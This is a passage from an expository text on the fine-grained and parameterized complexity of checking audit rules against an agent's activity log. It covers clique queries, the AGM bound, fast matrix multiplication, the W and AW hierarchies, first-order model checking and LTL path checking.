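Molter explains that the new satisfiability algorithms don't obviously refute the grid hypothesis, because direct translations of the grid problem into satisfiability use clauses of growing length or introduce so many variables that the savings disappear. This is weaker support than ETH once had, because researchers tried for decades to refute ETH before an AI model succeeded, and Szeider proposed the grid hypothesis as a replacement only after that.

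The k-clique bound also becomes weaker when stated in terms of query length, because cliques place many atoms on few variables. A k-clique query has about k²/2 atoms, so for a query with q atoms the bound only excludes exponents that grow more slowly than √q. A query with 45 atoms can describe a clique on ten variables or a sparse pattern on 30 variables in which each variable appears in three atoms. Nested loops take n¹⁰ steps for the clique and n³⁰ for the sparse pattern, and the clique bound leaves open whether every query of this length can be answered in about n¹⁰ steps.

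Later work by Marx on general patterns almost closed this gap. The proof fits satisfiability problems directly into sparse patterns, without going through cliques. These patterns are so well connected that removing a few variables doesn't break them into small parts. If ETH holds, the exponent for queries with q atoms can't grow more slowly than q / log q. For 4,950 atoms, the length of a 100-clique query, √q is about 70 and q / log q is about 400, ignoring constant factors. This theorem and the one for cliques both depend on ETH, which can no longer be assumed.

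### Listing every clique among a million links

Nested loops try nᵏ combinations even though most pairs of entries in the log have no link. A better program starts from the m links. For each entry, it lists the neighbours that have more links than the entry does, using position in the log to break ties. Each list has at most √(2m) entries, which is 1,414 for the log. If an entry had 1,500 neighbours on its list, each of them would have at least 1,500 links. Since each link has only two ends, the log would need more than 1.1 million links, but it has only about 1 million.

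To find all triangles, the program takes each entry u and each neighbour v on its list, then checks whether v is linked to each other entry w on the same list. This takes at most m · 1,414 lookups, or about 1.4 seconds. The program finds each triangle when u is the triangle's first member in the order. For larger cliques of size k, it picks more entries from the same list, and each one multiplies the work by up to 1,414, so the total grows as m to the power k/2.

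| k | Atoms in the query | Nested loops, nᵏ | Listing from links, m^(k/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 32 years | 1 second |
| 4 | 6 | 32 million years | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 3 × 10¹³ years | 12 days |
| 6 | 15 | 3 × 10¹⁹ years | 32 years |
| 10 | 45 | 3 × 10⁴³ years | 3 × 10¹³ years |

The worst case is a log in which all the links are among about 1,414 entries, each linked to every other. It contains 470 million triangles, and a program that lists them needs at least one step for each. The times in the table leave out factors that depend only on k, which can be large. For k = 6, this log contains 1.1 · 10¹⁶ cliques rather than 10¹⁸, so listing each of them once would take about four months instead of 32 years.

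Albert Atserias, Martin Grohe and Marx found a formula for the largest possible number of answers to any such query, now called the AGM bound after their initials. Each atom gets a weight between 0 and 1 so that, for every variable, the weights of the atoms containing it add up to at least 1. If every relation has at most m rows, the query has at most m^w answers, where w is the smallest possible total weight. In the triangle query, each variable is in two atoms, so weights of 1/2 are enough, for a total of 3/2. In the k-clique query, each variable is in k−1 atoms, so weights of 1/(k−1) are enough, for a total of k/2. Atserias, Grohe and Marx also proved that, for every query, there are databases on which it has essentially this many answers.

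Ordinary database software joins, or combines, two tables at a time, which can take much longer than this. Suppose that one entry in the log used 500,000 others and that another 500,000 entries used it. Combining Used(x, y) with Used(y, z) then produces 250 billion chains, which takes about four minutes, and the third atom of the triangle query may rule out all of them. Worst-case optimal join algorithms avoid these intermediate tables. They choose a value for one variable at a time and immediately check it against every atom that contains the variable. Their running time matches the AGM bound for every query, apart from small factors.

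This lower limit on listing depends on no unproved hypothesis, since a program can't write down a billion answers in fewer than a billion steps. But it doesn't apply to a check, which only has to answer yes or no. On the packed log, a check can answer "yes" immediately, because any three of the 1,414 entries form a triangle. Checking is harder on logs with many links and no triangle. For example, if each of 1,000 entries uses all of another 1,000 and there are no other links, the log has a million links and no triangles, but a search through the links takes up to a billion steps to confirm that there are none.

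### Deciding with matrix multiplication

In 1978, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh found a way to detect triangles without examining them one at a time. Their method represents the links as a matrix A, a square table with a row and a column for every entry. A cell contains 1 if its two entries have a link in either direction and 0 otherwise. Multiplying A by itself gives, for each pair (x, z), the number of entries y that have links to both x and z. The log has a triangle exactly when this number is positive for some pair that also has a link.

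The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, as many as three nested loops. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that about n^2.81 are enough. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that such methods can approach, and decades of work lowered the best upper bound on it to 2.371339. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) gave their own version for every field, meaning every number system with the four basic operations. The proof uses a way to multiply polynomials with few multiplications. The product of a polynomial with a coefficients and one with b coefficients is determined by its values at a + b − 1 points, so a + b − 1 multiplications are enough instead of a · b. The proof then splits large polynomial products into many matrix products.

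In late November OpenAI claimed to have proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected 2.

If a log of a million entries had links between a large share of its pairs, this would cut the time for finding a triangle from 32 years to nine hours. The previous record method would take two days. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be very large in the fastest known methods, and Maier expects no change in practical computing. The log in this example actually has only a million links, so storing them in a matrix of 10¹² cells would also be wasteful.

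Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick found a way to use matrix multiplication when links are scarce. Their proof, which Mengel gives, divides the entries into light ones, with at most m to the power (ω−1)/(ω+1) links, and heavy ones, with more. For the log and ω = 9/4, the threshold is 203 links.

To find triangles with at least one light entry, a program pairs each link of a light entry with every other link of that entry and looks up the third side. Each link has at most 203 such pairings, so this takes about 200 million steps. All other triangles lie entirely among the heavy entries. Fewer than 10,000 entries can have more than 203 links, so the program multiplies a much smaller matrix for them, which takes a similar number of steps. The whole method takes m^(2ω/(ω+1)) steps, or m^(18/13) with the new exponent.

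For a million links this takes 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.3 under the previous record and one second for listing. If ω were 2, the exponent would be 4/3 and the time 0.1 seconds. The new bound is the most important change to matrix multiplication in decades, but it saves the auditor only a tenth of a second on this query, before allowing for constant factors.

A method that Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak published in 1985 saves more steps for larger cliques. When k is divisible by 3, any k-clique splits into three cliques of k/3 entries each. The method builds a new graph in which each clique of k/3 entries becomes a single point, and links two points if their entries together form a clique of 2k/3 entries. A triangle in the new graph is a k-clique in the old one. The new graph has at most n^(k/3) points, so the search takes n^(ωk/3) steps, or n^(0.75k) with the new exponent.

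For 6-cliques in the log, the points of the new graph are the million links. Two points are neighbours if their four ends are different entries, all linked to one another. Finding a triangle among a million points takes 10^13.5 steps, or nine hours, compared with the table's 32 years for listing all 6-cliques. For a 9-clique, the same method needs more than 5,000 years.

A 5-clique splits into two pairs and a single entry. Finding one requires multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix. The product shows, for every two pairs, whether some fifth entry is linked to all four members. Amanov and colleagues show that this multiplication takes barely more than n⁴ steps, about as many as writing down the result. For a log with a million links among roughly 1,414 entries, the result has a cell for every pair of links, or 10¹² in total. Filling them takes about 17 minutes, instead of the 12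 days in the table.

All these methods speed up the search by reducing the exponent of n or m by a fixed proportion. Matrix multiplication makes it feasible to find larger cliques, but its exponent of 0.75k still grows linearly with k, so it is consistent with the bound that excludes n^o(k).

### Why the lower bound of 9/4 doesn't settle the matter

The exact value of ω does not imply that finding a triangle takes at least n^(9/4) steps, because OpenAI's lower bound is about arithmetic circuits, programs that only add, subtract, multiply and divide. Such a circuit has to produce every cell of the product of two n-by-n matrices as an exact formula that is valid for all input numbers, which takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. A program that looks for a triangle has a much easier task. Its inputs are all 0 or 1, it only has to answer yes or no, and it can choose what to examine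 next based on what it has found so far.

The Triangle Detection Hypothesis is the separate assumption that triangles are nonetheless this hard to find. *Asteroidal Triples and Friends in (Likely Necessary) Matrix Multiplication Time* (2026) states it as a lower bound of n^(ω−o(1)). The main evidence is that triangle detection and Boolean matrix multiplication, which records only whether each cell of the product is zero, can be translated into each other. A clearly faster than cubic algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. But the translations don't preserve the exact exponent, so a proof that Boolean multiplication needs n^(9/4) steps would not by itself carry over to triangles.

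The new value of ω makes the hypothesis stronger. When ω could still have been 2, the hypothesis allowed for finding a triangle in little more than the time it takes to read the matrix. With ω = 9/4, it implies that detection takes longer than reading by a factor of about n^(1/4), which is about 32 when n is a million.

Researchers have also looked for combinatorial algorithms, which work directly with the links and avoid the algebraic cancellations behind fast matrix multiplication. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in $n^3/2^{\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$ Time* (Cui, Liu and Woodruff, 2026) gives the fastest known combinatorial algorithm for Boolean matrix multiplication, and known translations extend the improvement to k-clique for every fixed k.

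Their algorithm breaks the graph into pieces that are either sparse or spread out so evenly that nearly every pair of points has a common neighbour. In a sparse piece, it examines the few links one by one. Suppose that in an even piece at most one pair in a thousand lacks a common neighbour. If more than one pair in a thousand has a direct link, some linked pair must also have a common neighbour. These three points form a triangle, so the algorithm can answer "yes" without finding it. The saving grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The proof uses a parameter d of at least 640, with 2ᵈ no larger than about √n, so it applies only to graphs with at least about 2¹²⁸⁰ points. A further hypothesis is that no combinatorial algorithm can reduce the exponent below 3.

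### The exponent of one particular query

W[1]-hardness gives no information to an auditor who has only one rule to check. It concerns how the exponent changes as k increases, but in the triangle query k is fixed at 3. Mengel notes that parameterized complexity results in general apply only to infinite classes of queries. Data complexity doesn't help either, because it classifies every conjunctive query as easy.

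The aim of fine-grained complexity is to find the best exponent for each query separately. Its results are conditional. They show that if a well-studied problem X can't be solved faster than by the known algorithm, then problem Y can't be solved faster either. The best-understood question is which queries can be answered in linear time, roughly one pass over the data. Acyclic queries, whose atoms fit together like a tree, can. For the triangle query, the usual assumption is the Triangle Hypothesis, that no algorithm can find a triangle among m links in time close to m. A stronger version puts the limit at m^(4/3), a little below the m^(18/13) that the Alon–Yuster–Zwick method achieves.

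The Triangle Hypothesis implies that many other cyclic queries also need more than linear time. Suppose the log has four kinds of links and the rule asks for four entries in a ring:

Used(x, y) ∧ Copied(y, z) ∧ Edited(z, w) ∧ Reviewed(w, x)

Suppose Used, Copied and Edited each contain all the links of some graph, in both directions, and Reviewed links each entry only to itself. Then w and x must be the same entry, so the other three links form a ring exactly when the graph has a triangle. A linear-time check for rings of four would therefore detect triangles in any graph in linear time. Mengel proves the same for every cyclic query whose atoms all have two places and use different relations.

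The condition about different relations is necessary. For example, the rule "x used y and z, and both of those used w" has four atoms arranged in a ring, all with the relation Used. Because y and z can be the same entry, the query is true whenever x used y and y used w, so the check only has to look for a chain of two links.

For the ring with four different relations, the best combinatorial algorithms take about m^1.5 steps. The tutorial *Query Optimization and Evaluation via Information Theory* (2026) gives a faster method, based on matrix multiplication, whose exponent is (4ω−1)/(2ω+1). With ω = 9/4 the exponent is 16/11, which reduces the time on the log from one second to about half a second. Such exponents come from analysing queries individually. Every Boolean conjunctive query has an algorithm with some fixed exponent, but *Jaguar* (2026) notes that there is no general description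 of how to find the lowest one.

Mengel admits that researchers have less confidence in the hypotheses of fine-grained complexity than in older assumptions such as P ≠ NP, and one of them, about relations with more than two places, has already failed. Suppose the log stores triples of entries that came from the same conversation, and a rule asks for four entries such that every three of them form a stored triple. Each variable is in three of the four atoms, so giving each atom a weight of 1/3 is enough, and by the AGM bound there are at most m^(4/3) answers. For a million triples, that many answers would take a tenth of a second to produce. Mengel showed in 2025 that if the Hyperclique Hypothesis holds, the known algorithms for versions of this query with five or more variables are optimal even for a yes-or-no answer.

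*Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) refuted that hypothesis with a proof that ChatGPT 6 Pro found. The main evidence for the hypothesis was a theorem that a certain formula for counting hypercliques needs about nᵏ terms if written as a single sum of simple products. But a program doesn't have to compute the formula in that form. For example, the product (x₁z₁ + … + xₙzₙ) · (y₁w₁ + … + yₙwₙ) takes 2n + 1 multiplications as it stands, but has n² terms when multiplied out. The new algorithm uses several layers of products in a similar way and is faster than exhaustive search for every k.

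The improvement has no practical value for checking a log. The exponent falls from k to k − ε, where ε shrinks doubly exponentially as k increases. If ε were 2⁻¹⁶ for k = 4, the program would save one step in five thousand on a log of a million entries.

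## Specifications that mix "for every" and "there is"

A conjunctive query only makes demands on the entries it names. Many audit rules also relate those entries to the rest of the log, and this takes a "for every". Suppose an auditor suspects that the agent wrote all its emails from a handful of files. The rule "some k files exist such that every email used data from at least one of them" is

∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y ( Email(y) → ( Used(y, x₁) ∨ … ∨ Used(y, xₖ) ) )

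This is a version of the k-dominating set problem, which asks for k points in a graph such that every other point is linked to one of them. Any graph can be turned into a log of this kind by making each point into one file and one email, where an email uses a file if their points are linked or are the same. Then k files cover all the emails exactly when the k corresponding points dominate the graph.

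### What one "for every" adds

Like k-clique, this problem is in NP, because a program can check ten proposed files in one pass over the links. The search is harder than for a clique, where a program can drop a partial selection as soon as two of its entries have no link. Here, missing some of the emails doesn't rule out a selection of nine files, because the tenth may cover the rest. The log can hold 1,000 files and 1,000 emails with links between any of them, and there are 2.6 · 10²³ ways to choose ten of the files. Trying them all at a billion per second would take eight million years.

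Rod Downey and Michael Fellows, who introduced the W hierarchy, classified such problems by translating them into Boolean formulas and asking for a satisfying assignment with exactly k true variables. For k-clique, the formula has a variable for each point and a clause "not both" for each pair of points without a link, so every clause has two alternatives. For the email rule, the formula has a variable for each file and a clause for each email listing the files it used, which can number in the hundreds. W[1] is the class for formulas with at most three alternatives per clause, and W[2] is the class for formulas with clauses of any length. Downey reports in *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer* that dominating set is equivalent to the problem for clauses of any length, which makes it W[2]-complete.

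In ordinary satisfiability the length of clauses hardly matters, because extra variables let us split a long clause into short ones. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or z" together with "not z or c or d". This trick fails when exactly k variables must be true, because some of the extra variables must be true as well, and how many depends on the number of clauses, not on k. Downey and Fellows came to believe that no translation from long clauses to short ones keeps the new parameter bounded by a function of k. If they are right, k-dominating set is strictly harder than k-clique.

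The number of quantifiers doesn't by itself determine whether a problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Vertex cover, in which the chosen entries must touch every link, needs two "for every" variables where dominating set needs one, yet it is fixed-parameter tractable. Downey compares the two problems for choosing 50 points out of 10¹². For dominating set, essentially the only known method is to try all of the roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ selections. For vertex cover, an algorithm takes on the order of 1.2738ᵏ + kn steps, or 14 hours on the machine assumed here. Vertex cover is easier because an untouched link can be fixed only by choosing one of its two entries, while an uncovered email may have used hundreds of files, any of which could cover it.

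Longer sequences of quantifiers lead to higher classes. Flum and Grohe, in *Model-Checking Problems as a Basis for Parameterized Intractability*, distinguish two ways of lengthening them. Adding single quantifiers after the first block leads up the W hierarchy, while adding whole blocks of any length leads up a second hierarchy, called A.

| Shape of the sentence | Checking is complete for |
|---|---|
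| ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ | W[1], which equals A[1] |
| ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y | W[2] |
| ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y ∃z | W[3] |
| ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y₁ … ∀yⱼ | A[2] |
| any first-order sentence | AW[*] |

### First-order logic and alternating choices

The last row of the table comes from Downey, Fellows and Taylor (1996), who proved in *The Parameterized Complexity of Relational Database Queries* that checking first-order sentences, with the length of the sentence as the parameter, is complete for AW[*]. The standard problem for this class is again about Boolean formulas, but now the variables come in any number of groups, and each group has its own number k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on. The question is whether there is a choice of k₁ variables from the first group such that, for every choice of k₂ variables from the second, there is a choice of k₃ from the third, and so on, that makes the formula true.

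We turn this problem into a check by storing the formula as a database. The Boolean variables and the clauses become entries, relations record which variable occurs in which clause, and labels record the groups. The sentence to check is "there are k₁ different entries in group 1 such that for all k₂ different entries in group 2 …", ending with the condition that the chosen variables make every clause true. Its length depends on k₁, k₂ and so on, not on the size of the formula.

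The other direction is easiest to see with a rule. Suppose the auditor asks whether one confidential file reached every email through exactly one entry in between:

∃x ( Secret(x) ∧ ∀y ( Email(y) → ∃z ( Used(y, z) ∧ Used(z, x) ) ) )

The formula has three groups of Boolean variables, with one variable for each confidential file, one for each email and one for each entry that could be z. Choosing a variable from a group assigns the corresponding file, email or entry to x, y or z respectively. For each email and each entry that the email did not use, a clause forbids choosing both, and similar clauses cover the pairs of z and x. If one entry in ten is an email, there are about 10¹¹ clauses of the first kind alone. This is a large number, but the theory allows the number of clauses to grow as any fixed power of n.

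Longer blocks cause a complication. If a rule has two "for every" variables in a row, the choice from their group could contain two values for the first and none for the second. The rule doesn't apply to such a choice, so the formula must be true whenever one occurs. Flum and Grohe ensure this by adding a few variables to the last group.

Formulas with more layers of "and" and "or" don't lead to a harder class, which is why the name has a star where the other classes have a number. Each extra layer only adds a quantifier to the end of the sentence, and first-order sentences can already alternate between "for every" and "there is" any number of times.

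AW[*] contains every level of the W hierarchy, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for first-order sentences would also find k-cliques. A fixed-parameter algorithm for k-clique would refute the assumption FPT ≠ W[1], but the exponent for first-order sentences might still have to grow with their length. The case against a fast general checker is therefore stronger for first-order logic than for conjunctive queries, though it is still a conjecture that none exists. The conjecture is about checkers that must handle every kind of object. Eleftheriadis (2026) notes in *Flip-packability* that the problem becomes tractable on restricted classes such as planar graphs.

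### A circuit written as a sentence

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis gave a different proof that first-order sentences are hard to check, starting from a problem about circuits. The circuit has alternating layers of "and" and "or" gates, with an "or" gate at the top and no "not" gates. The problem is to decide whether setting some k inputs to true and the rest to false makes the output true. It is complete for W[P], a class above all the numbered levels of the W hierarchy.

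The database has a single relation, Wire(x, y), which holds when gate x receives a signal from y. The sentence begins by naming k inputs. In the lowest layer, an "or" gate is true if it has a wire from one of them. In a higher layer, an "or" gate x is true if

∃y ( Wire(x, y) ∧ ∀x ( Wire(y, x) → "x is true" ) )

In words, some "and" gate y feeds x, and all the "or" gates that feed y are true. The quoted words in the formula stand for the same formula one pair of layers further down. Each layer can reuse the names x and y, because the old value of x is no longer needed once y has been chosen. The whole sentence therefore uses only k + 2 variables, however deep the circuit is, so ten inputs and a hundred layers take twelve variables.

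This makes the problem W[P]-hard when the parameter is the number of variables. The sentence's length grows with the number of layers in the circuit, which k does not limit. When the parameter is length, the construction therefore works only for circuits of a fixed depth, which gives hardness for each numbered level W[t] but no matching upper limit. Downey and colleagues proved both limits for this parameter, giving the difficulty of first-order logic an exact place in the hierarchy.

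### The exponent for a fixed number of quantifiers

Someone with one rule to check needs to know the exponent for that rule. Nested loops take 32 years to check the confidential-file rule above because it has three quantifiers. Williams (2014), in *Faster decision of first-order graph properties*, gave the first algorithms that are faster than nested loops for every first-order sentence over graphs.

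For this rule, the algorithm builds two matrices. The first has a 1 wherever email y used entry z, and the second has a 1 wherever entry z used file x. Their product gives the number of entries linking each email to each file. The algorithm then looks for a confidential file with a positive number for every email. For other rules, it builds a similar table for the first two variables and reads it according to their quantifiers. If the last quantifier is "for every", it checks the opposite of the rule and reverses the answer. An "or" may require several products.

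Williams proved that every sentence with three quantifiers can be checked in about n^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. With the new value of ω, 9/4, checking the log takes nine hours. For k quantifiers, the program tries all values of the first k − 3 variables and uses the three-quantifier method for the last three. This takes about n^(k−3+ω) steps, which is n^(k−0.75) with the new value.

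Williams lowers the exponent to k − 1 for nine or more quantifiers by multiplying long, narrow matrices. The limit of nine comes from the multiplication methods of 2014. With the newer method of Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, the same proof works for five or more.

Fast multiplication thus removes about one loop in total, whereas for cliques it removes a quarter of the exponent. Finding a 9-clique takes n^6.75 steps, while finding nine points that dominate a graph takes about n⁹. The algorithms also require relations with at most two places. Williams points out that extending the same approach to three places would need a fast three-dimensional version of matrix multiplication.

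### Using the list of links

The matrices have a cell for every pair of entries, although only one pair in a million is linked. In *Completeness for First-Order Properties on Sparse Structures with Algorithmic Applications*, Gao, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2016) measure running time in terms of m, the total number of rows in all the relations. Checking a sentence with k + 1 quantifiers then takes O(mᵏ) steps.

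The saving comes from the last two quantifiers, which together need only one pass. To check the rule "for every email there is an approval that it did not use", the program can count the approvals in the log once, count how many of them each email used, and compare each email's count with the total. It never has to list the missing links, of which there are almost 10¹². If the rule has more quantifiers, the program makes one such pass for each combination of values of the earlier variables.

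The program checks the confidential-file rule the same way. For each confidential file x, it marks the entries that used x and then checks whether every email used a marked entry. If all million entries were candidates for x, a million passes would take 17 minutes, but the check takes under two minutes if one entry in ten records a confidential file.

| Quantifiers | Nested loops | Matrix multiplication | List of links |
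|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 minutes | no gain | 1 millisecond |
| 3 | 32 years | 9 hours | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 32 million years | 1,000 years | 32 years |
| 5 | 3 × 10¹³ years | 32 million years | 32 million years |

These times leave out constant factors, and those in the last column apply only if every relation in the rule has few rows. Before(x, y) has 5 · 10¹¹ rows when written out, so this method does not speed up checking a rule about the order of events.

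Gao and colleagues also improved on mᵏ with an algorithm that, for k ≥ 2, takes mᵏ / 2^Θ(√log m) steps, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If that constant were 1, the algorithm would be about 22 times faster on a million links, taking 45 seconds instead of 17 minutes. The speedup grows more slowly than any fixed power of m, so the exponent stays at k.

### Two files that no email used together

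The question of whether the exponent can fall below k leads to a single problem with three quantifiers. The rule "there are two confidential files that no email used together" is

∃x ∃y ( Secret(x) ∧ Secret(y) ∧ ∀z ( Email(z) → ¬( Used(z, x) ∧ Used(z, y) ) ) )

We can write each file as a row of zeros and ones, with one position per email and a 1 if the email used the file. Two rows are orthogonal if they share no 1, which means that no email used both files. With four emails, 1010 and 0101 are orthogonal, but 1010 and 0011 are not, because the third email used both files. Finding an orthogonal pair is the Orthogonal Vectors problem. The straightforward method compares all pairs of rows position by position. With 20,000 files and 100 emails that each used half of the files, the log has a million links and the comparison takes 20 seconds.

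Gao and colleagues proved that Orthogonal Vectors is complete for first-order sentences. That is, if some algorithm solved it in O(m^(2−ε)) steps for some ε > 0, then for every k ≥ 2, some algorithm would check every sentence with k + 1 quantifiers in O(m^(k−δ)) steps for some δ > 0. The converse also holds, because Orthogonal Vectors is itself a sentence with three quantifiers. *Fine-Grained Completeness for Optimization in P* (2021) describes such a speed-up for all first-order properties as "very surprising", because the class is so general and no such algorithm is known.

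The problem "two files such that every email used at least one of them", which is the rule at the start of this section with k = 2, is also equivalent to Orthogonal Vectors. Gao and colleagues translate the rule about a file that reached every email through one entry in between into Orthogonal Vectors, but give no translation back. A faster algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would therefore speed up checking this rule, but the converse may not hold. So the rule that switches quantifiers twice may be the easier of the two, although both have three quantifiers.

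### The lower bounds after the failure of SETH

Both papers also gave lower bounds assuming SETH. Gao and colleagues stated that, under SETH, some sentences with k + 1 quantifiers need m^(k−o(1)) steps. Williams stated that, for k ≥ 4, an algorithm that checks every sentence with k quantifiers in O(n^(k−1−ε)) steps would refute SETH. Since SETH is false, it no longer supports either bound.

Satisfiability can be reduced to Orthogonal Vectors by splitting a formula's variables into two halves. If the formula has 40 variables, each half has 2²⁰ assignments, about as many as the log has entries. Each assignment becomes a row with one position per clause, holding a 1 if the assignment fails to make that clause true and a 0 otherwise. An assignment to one half and an assignment to the other together satisfy the formula exactly when their rows are orthogonal. A fast way to find orthogonal rows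 would therefore give a fast way to solve satisfiability.

The algorithms of October 2026 solve satisfiability directly, without comparing lists of arbitrary rows, so they don't make Orthogonal Vectors any easier. The hypothesis that Orthogonal Vectors needs m^(2−o(1)) steps has lost its main support but has not been refuted. Gao and colleagues had already suggested a version for people who doubted SETH: for some k ≥ 2, there is a sentence with k + 1 quantifiers that no algorithm can check in O(m^(k−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. They proved, without assuming anything, that this is equivalent to the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis. That equivalence still holds, but the best available reason to think first-order checking needs the exponent k is now that nobody has found a faster algorithm.

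Williams's bound still has slightly more support. It relies on a theorem by Mihai Pătraşcu and Williams that a faster algorithm for dominating set could be used to solve formulas with v variables and clauses of any length in (2 − δ)ᵛ steps, times a polynomial in the number of clauses. The October algorithms are for a fixed clause length, so they don't by themselves achieve this. The assumption that no algorithm can is weaker than SETH and enough for the bound. After what happened to SETH, though, it would be unwise to rely heavily on this assumption.

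### Where the exponent provably grows

For recursive languages, no such assumptions are necessary. Vardi showed in 1982 (see the section on data complexity) that some fixpoint queries of size polynomial in k can be evaluated in nᵏ steps but not in nᵏ⁻¹. This result is based on the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems can be solved in nᵏ steps but not in nᵏ⁻¹.

A recursive query can simulate the machine that solves such a problem. Three entries from the log, read as digits in base one million, can represent 10¹⁸ different numbers, and k entries can represent nᵏ. A table with a few times k columns can therefore record what the machine does at each of its nᵏ steps. The query's rules need only describe how each step follows from the one before, and the system applies them until no new row appears. If a program could evaluate all such queries with a smaller exponent, it would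 solve the machine's problem faster than the theorem allows.

The proof needs tables whose width grows with k. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis note that Datalog becomes W[1]-complete if all tables, including those the rules build, have a fixed number of columns. The exponent then probably still depends on the query, but the evidence for this is the same as for cliques.

A first-order sentence cannot repeat a rule until nothing changes, so it cannot follow a machine through nᵏ steps in this way. The section on data complexity describes a more general obstacle. If P and PSPACE were equal, one exponent would be enough for all first-order sentences, so a proof that the exponent must grow would separate the two classes, which nobody knows how to do. The AW[*] result is the best available substitute for such a proof, but it leaves open the unlikely possibility that a fast general checker exists.

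### Counting words

People who judge a rule by its length usually count the wrong thing. Compare two rules an auditor might write:

- No email may use data from a confidential file, a deleted file, a file that belongs to a customer, or a file that lists salaries.
- Ten files together fed every email.

The first rule has 25 words and two quantifiers, one for the email and one for the file. The four kinds of file are labels that a program can look up while it reads the links once, which takes a few milliseconds. The second rule has six words and eleven quantifiers, because "ten" stands for ten variables. The general method for sparse logs takes m¹⁰ steps, or 3 × 10⁴³ years. Changing "ten" to "two" keeps the word count the same and reduces the time to 17 minutes.

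How hard a document is to check depends on how deeply its quantifiers are nested, not on their total number. A policy with fifty separate rules, each with two quantifiers, contains a hundred quantifiers, but a program can check the rules one at a time. If each rule takes a millisecond, the whole policy takes fifty milliseconds.

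## Specifications about the order of events in a log

Many rules for an agent concern the order in which events must happen. The fast method for sparse logs doesn't help with these rules, because the relation Before has too many rows. But the order has a simple structure, a single line from the first entry to the last. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about such a line, in 1977 to describe the behaviour of programs. The object is now a trace, a finite sequence of events with labels such as "delete" or "approval".

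### Rules without variables

An LTL formula has no variables for entries. It describes the trace from the position of one event, and its operators refer to later events. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, define the version for finite traces, which has uses in planning, robotics and the analysis of business processes. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has four main operators:

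- X a ("next"): there is a next event, and a holds there.
- F a ("eventually"): a holds at this event or a later one.
- G a ("always"): a holds at this event and all later ones.
- a U b ("until"): b holds at this event or a later one, and a holds at every event from here until then.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first event. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot with the formula G(low → X charge), which means that charging immediately follows every low-battery warning. A trace that ends with a warning violates this formula because there is no next event.

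The rule "nothing is deleted before approval is given" looks like ¬delete U approval. But this formula also requires an approval to arrive at some point, so it is false for an agent that received no approval and deleted nothing. The correct version allows for that case:

(¬delete U approval) ∨ G ¬delete

Past operators make such rules easier to write. The most useful is a S b ("since"), which means that b held at this event or an earlier one and a has held at every event after that. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic with Past and Bounds*, recommend past operators because the versions without them are unintuitive, and a mistake in their own example supports this. They write "b is always preceded by a" as G ¬(¬a U (b ∧ ¬a)). The G applies the condition from every event, including b itself, so the formula rejects a trace in which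 a comes first and b second. The formula is correct without the G.

### Filling in a table from the end

To check a formula, a program can build a table with a row for each subformula and a column for each event. Here is the table for the deletion rule and a trace of five events:

| | read | email | approval | delete | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | no | no | no | yes | no |
| ¬delete | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
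| approval | no | no | yes | no | no |
| ¬delete U approval | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| G ¬delete | no | no | no | no | yes |
| whole rule | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The program starts with the last column and works backwards. An "until" holds at an event if its second part holds there, or if its first part holds there and the "until" holds at the next event. Each cell depends only on its own column and the one to its right, so the program fills it in a constant number of steps. The answer is in the bottom row of the first column. Here it is "yes", because the approval came before the deletion.

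The number of steps is the length of the formula times the length of the trace. With 20 subformulas and a million events, the program takes 20 million steps, or 20 milliseconds, and stores only two columns at a time. For past operators, it fills in the rows from left to right instead. If a formula mixes past and future operators, the program fills in one complete row at a time, starting with the smallest subformulas.

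Neither the size of the LTL formula nor the length of the log appears in an exponent, so even the combined complexity is polynomial. This is because each LTL subformula describes a single position, so we compute at most n values for it in a log of n entries. A first-order subformula with three free variables describes a triple of entries and can require n³ values.

The policy about revoked approvals, which takes 32 years with three nested loops, is short in LTL with past operators:

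G( email → (¬revocation S approval) )

The formula has seven subformulas and takes seven milliseconds to check. The row for "since" records whether an approval is in force, the same information that the one-pass program in the section on data complexity stores. If a reversed revocation counts as a new approval, replacing "approval" with "approval ∨ reversal" adds two rows and two milliseconds.

### How far the check can run in parallel

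Filling in the table takes polynomial time, so LTL path checking, the problem of checking a formula on one finite trace, is in P. Its exact complexity is unknown. The best known lower bound is NC¹, the complexity of evaluating a Boolean expression, because an LTL formula reduces to a Boolean expression when the trace has only one event. The exact complexity matters for hardware monitors, which can examine many events at once but would have to compute the table's columns one by one.

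Kuhtz and Finkbeiner proved that this waiting is unnecessary. Writing out the formula over the whole trace gives a circuit with about as many gates as the table has cells. The whole circuit may be impossible to draw in the plane without crossing wires, but the part for each operator can be drawn that way, and fast parallel methods exist for such circuits. In each round, the algorithm merges neighbouring operators, always starting where one of the inputs is already known, and removes a fixed share of them. A formula with 20 subformulas takes about five rounds. This places the problem in AC¹(logDCFL), which is inside NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input size.

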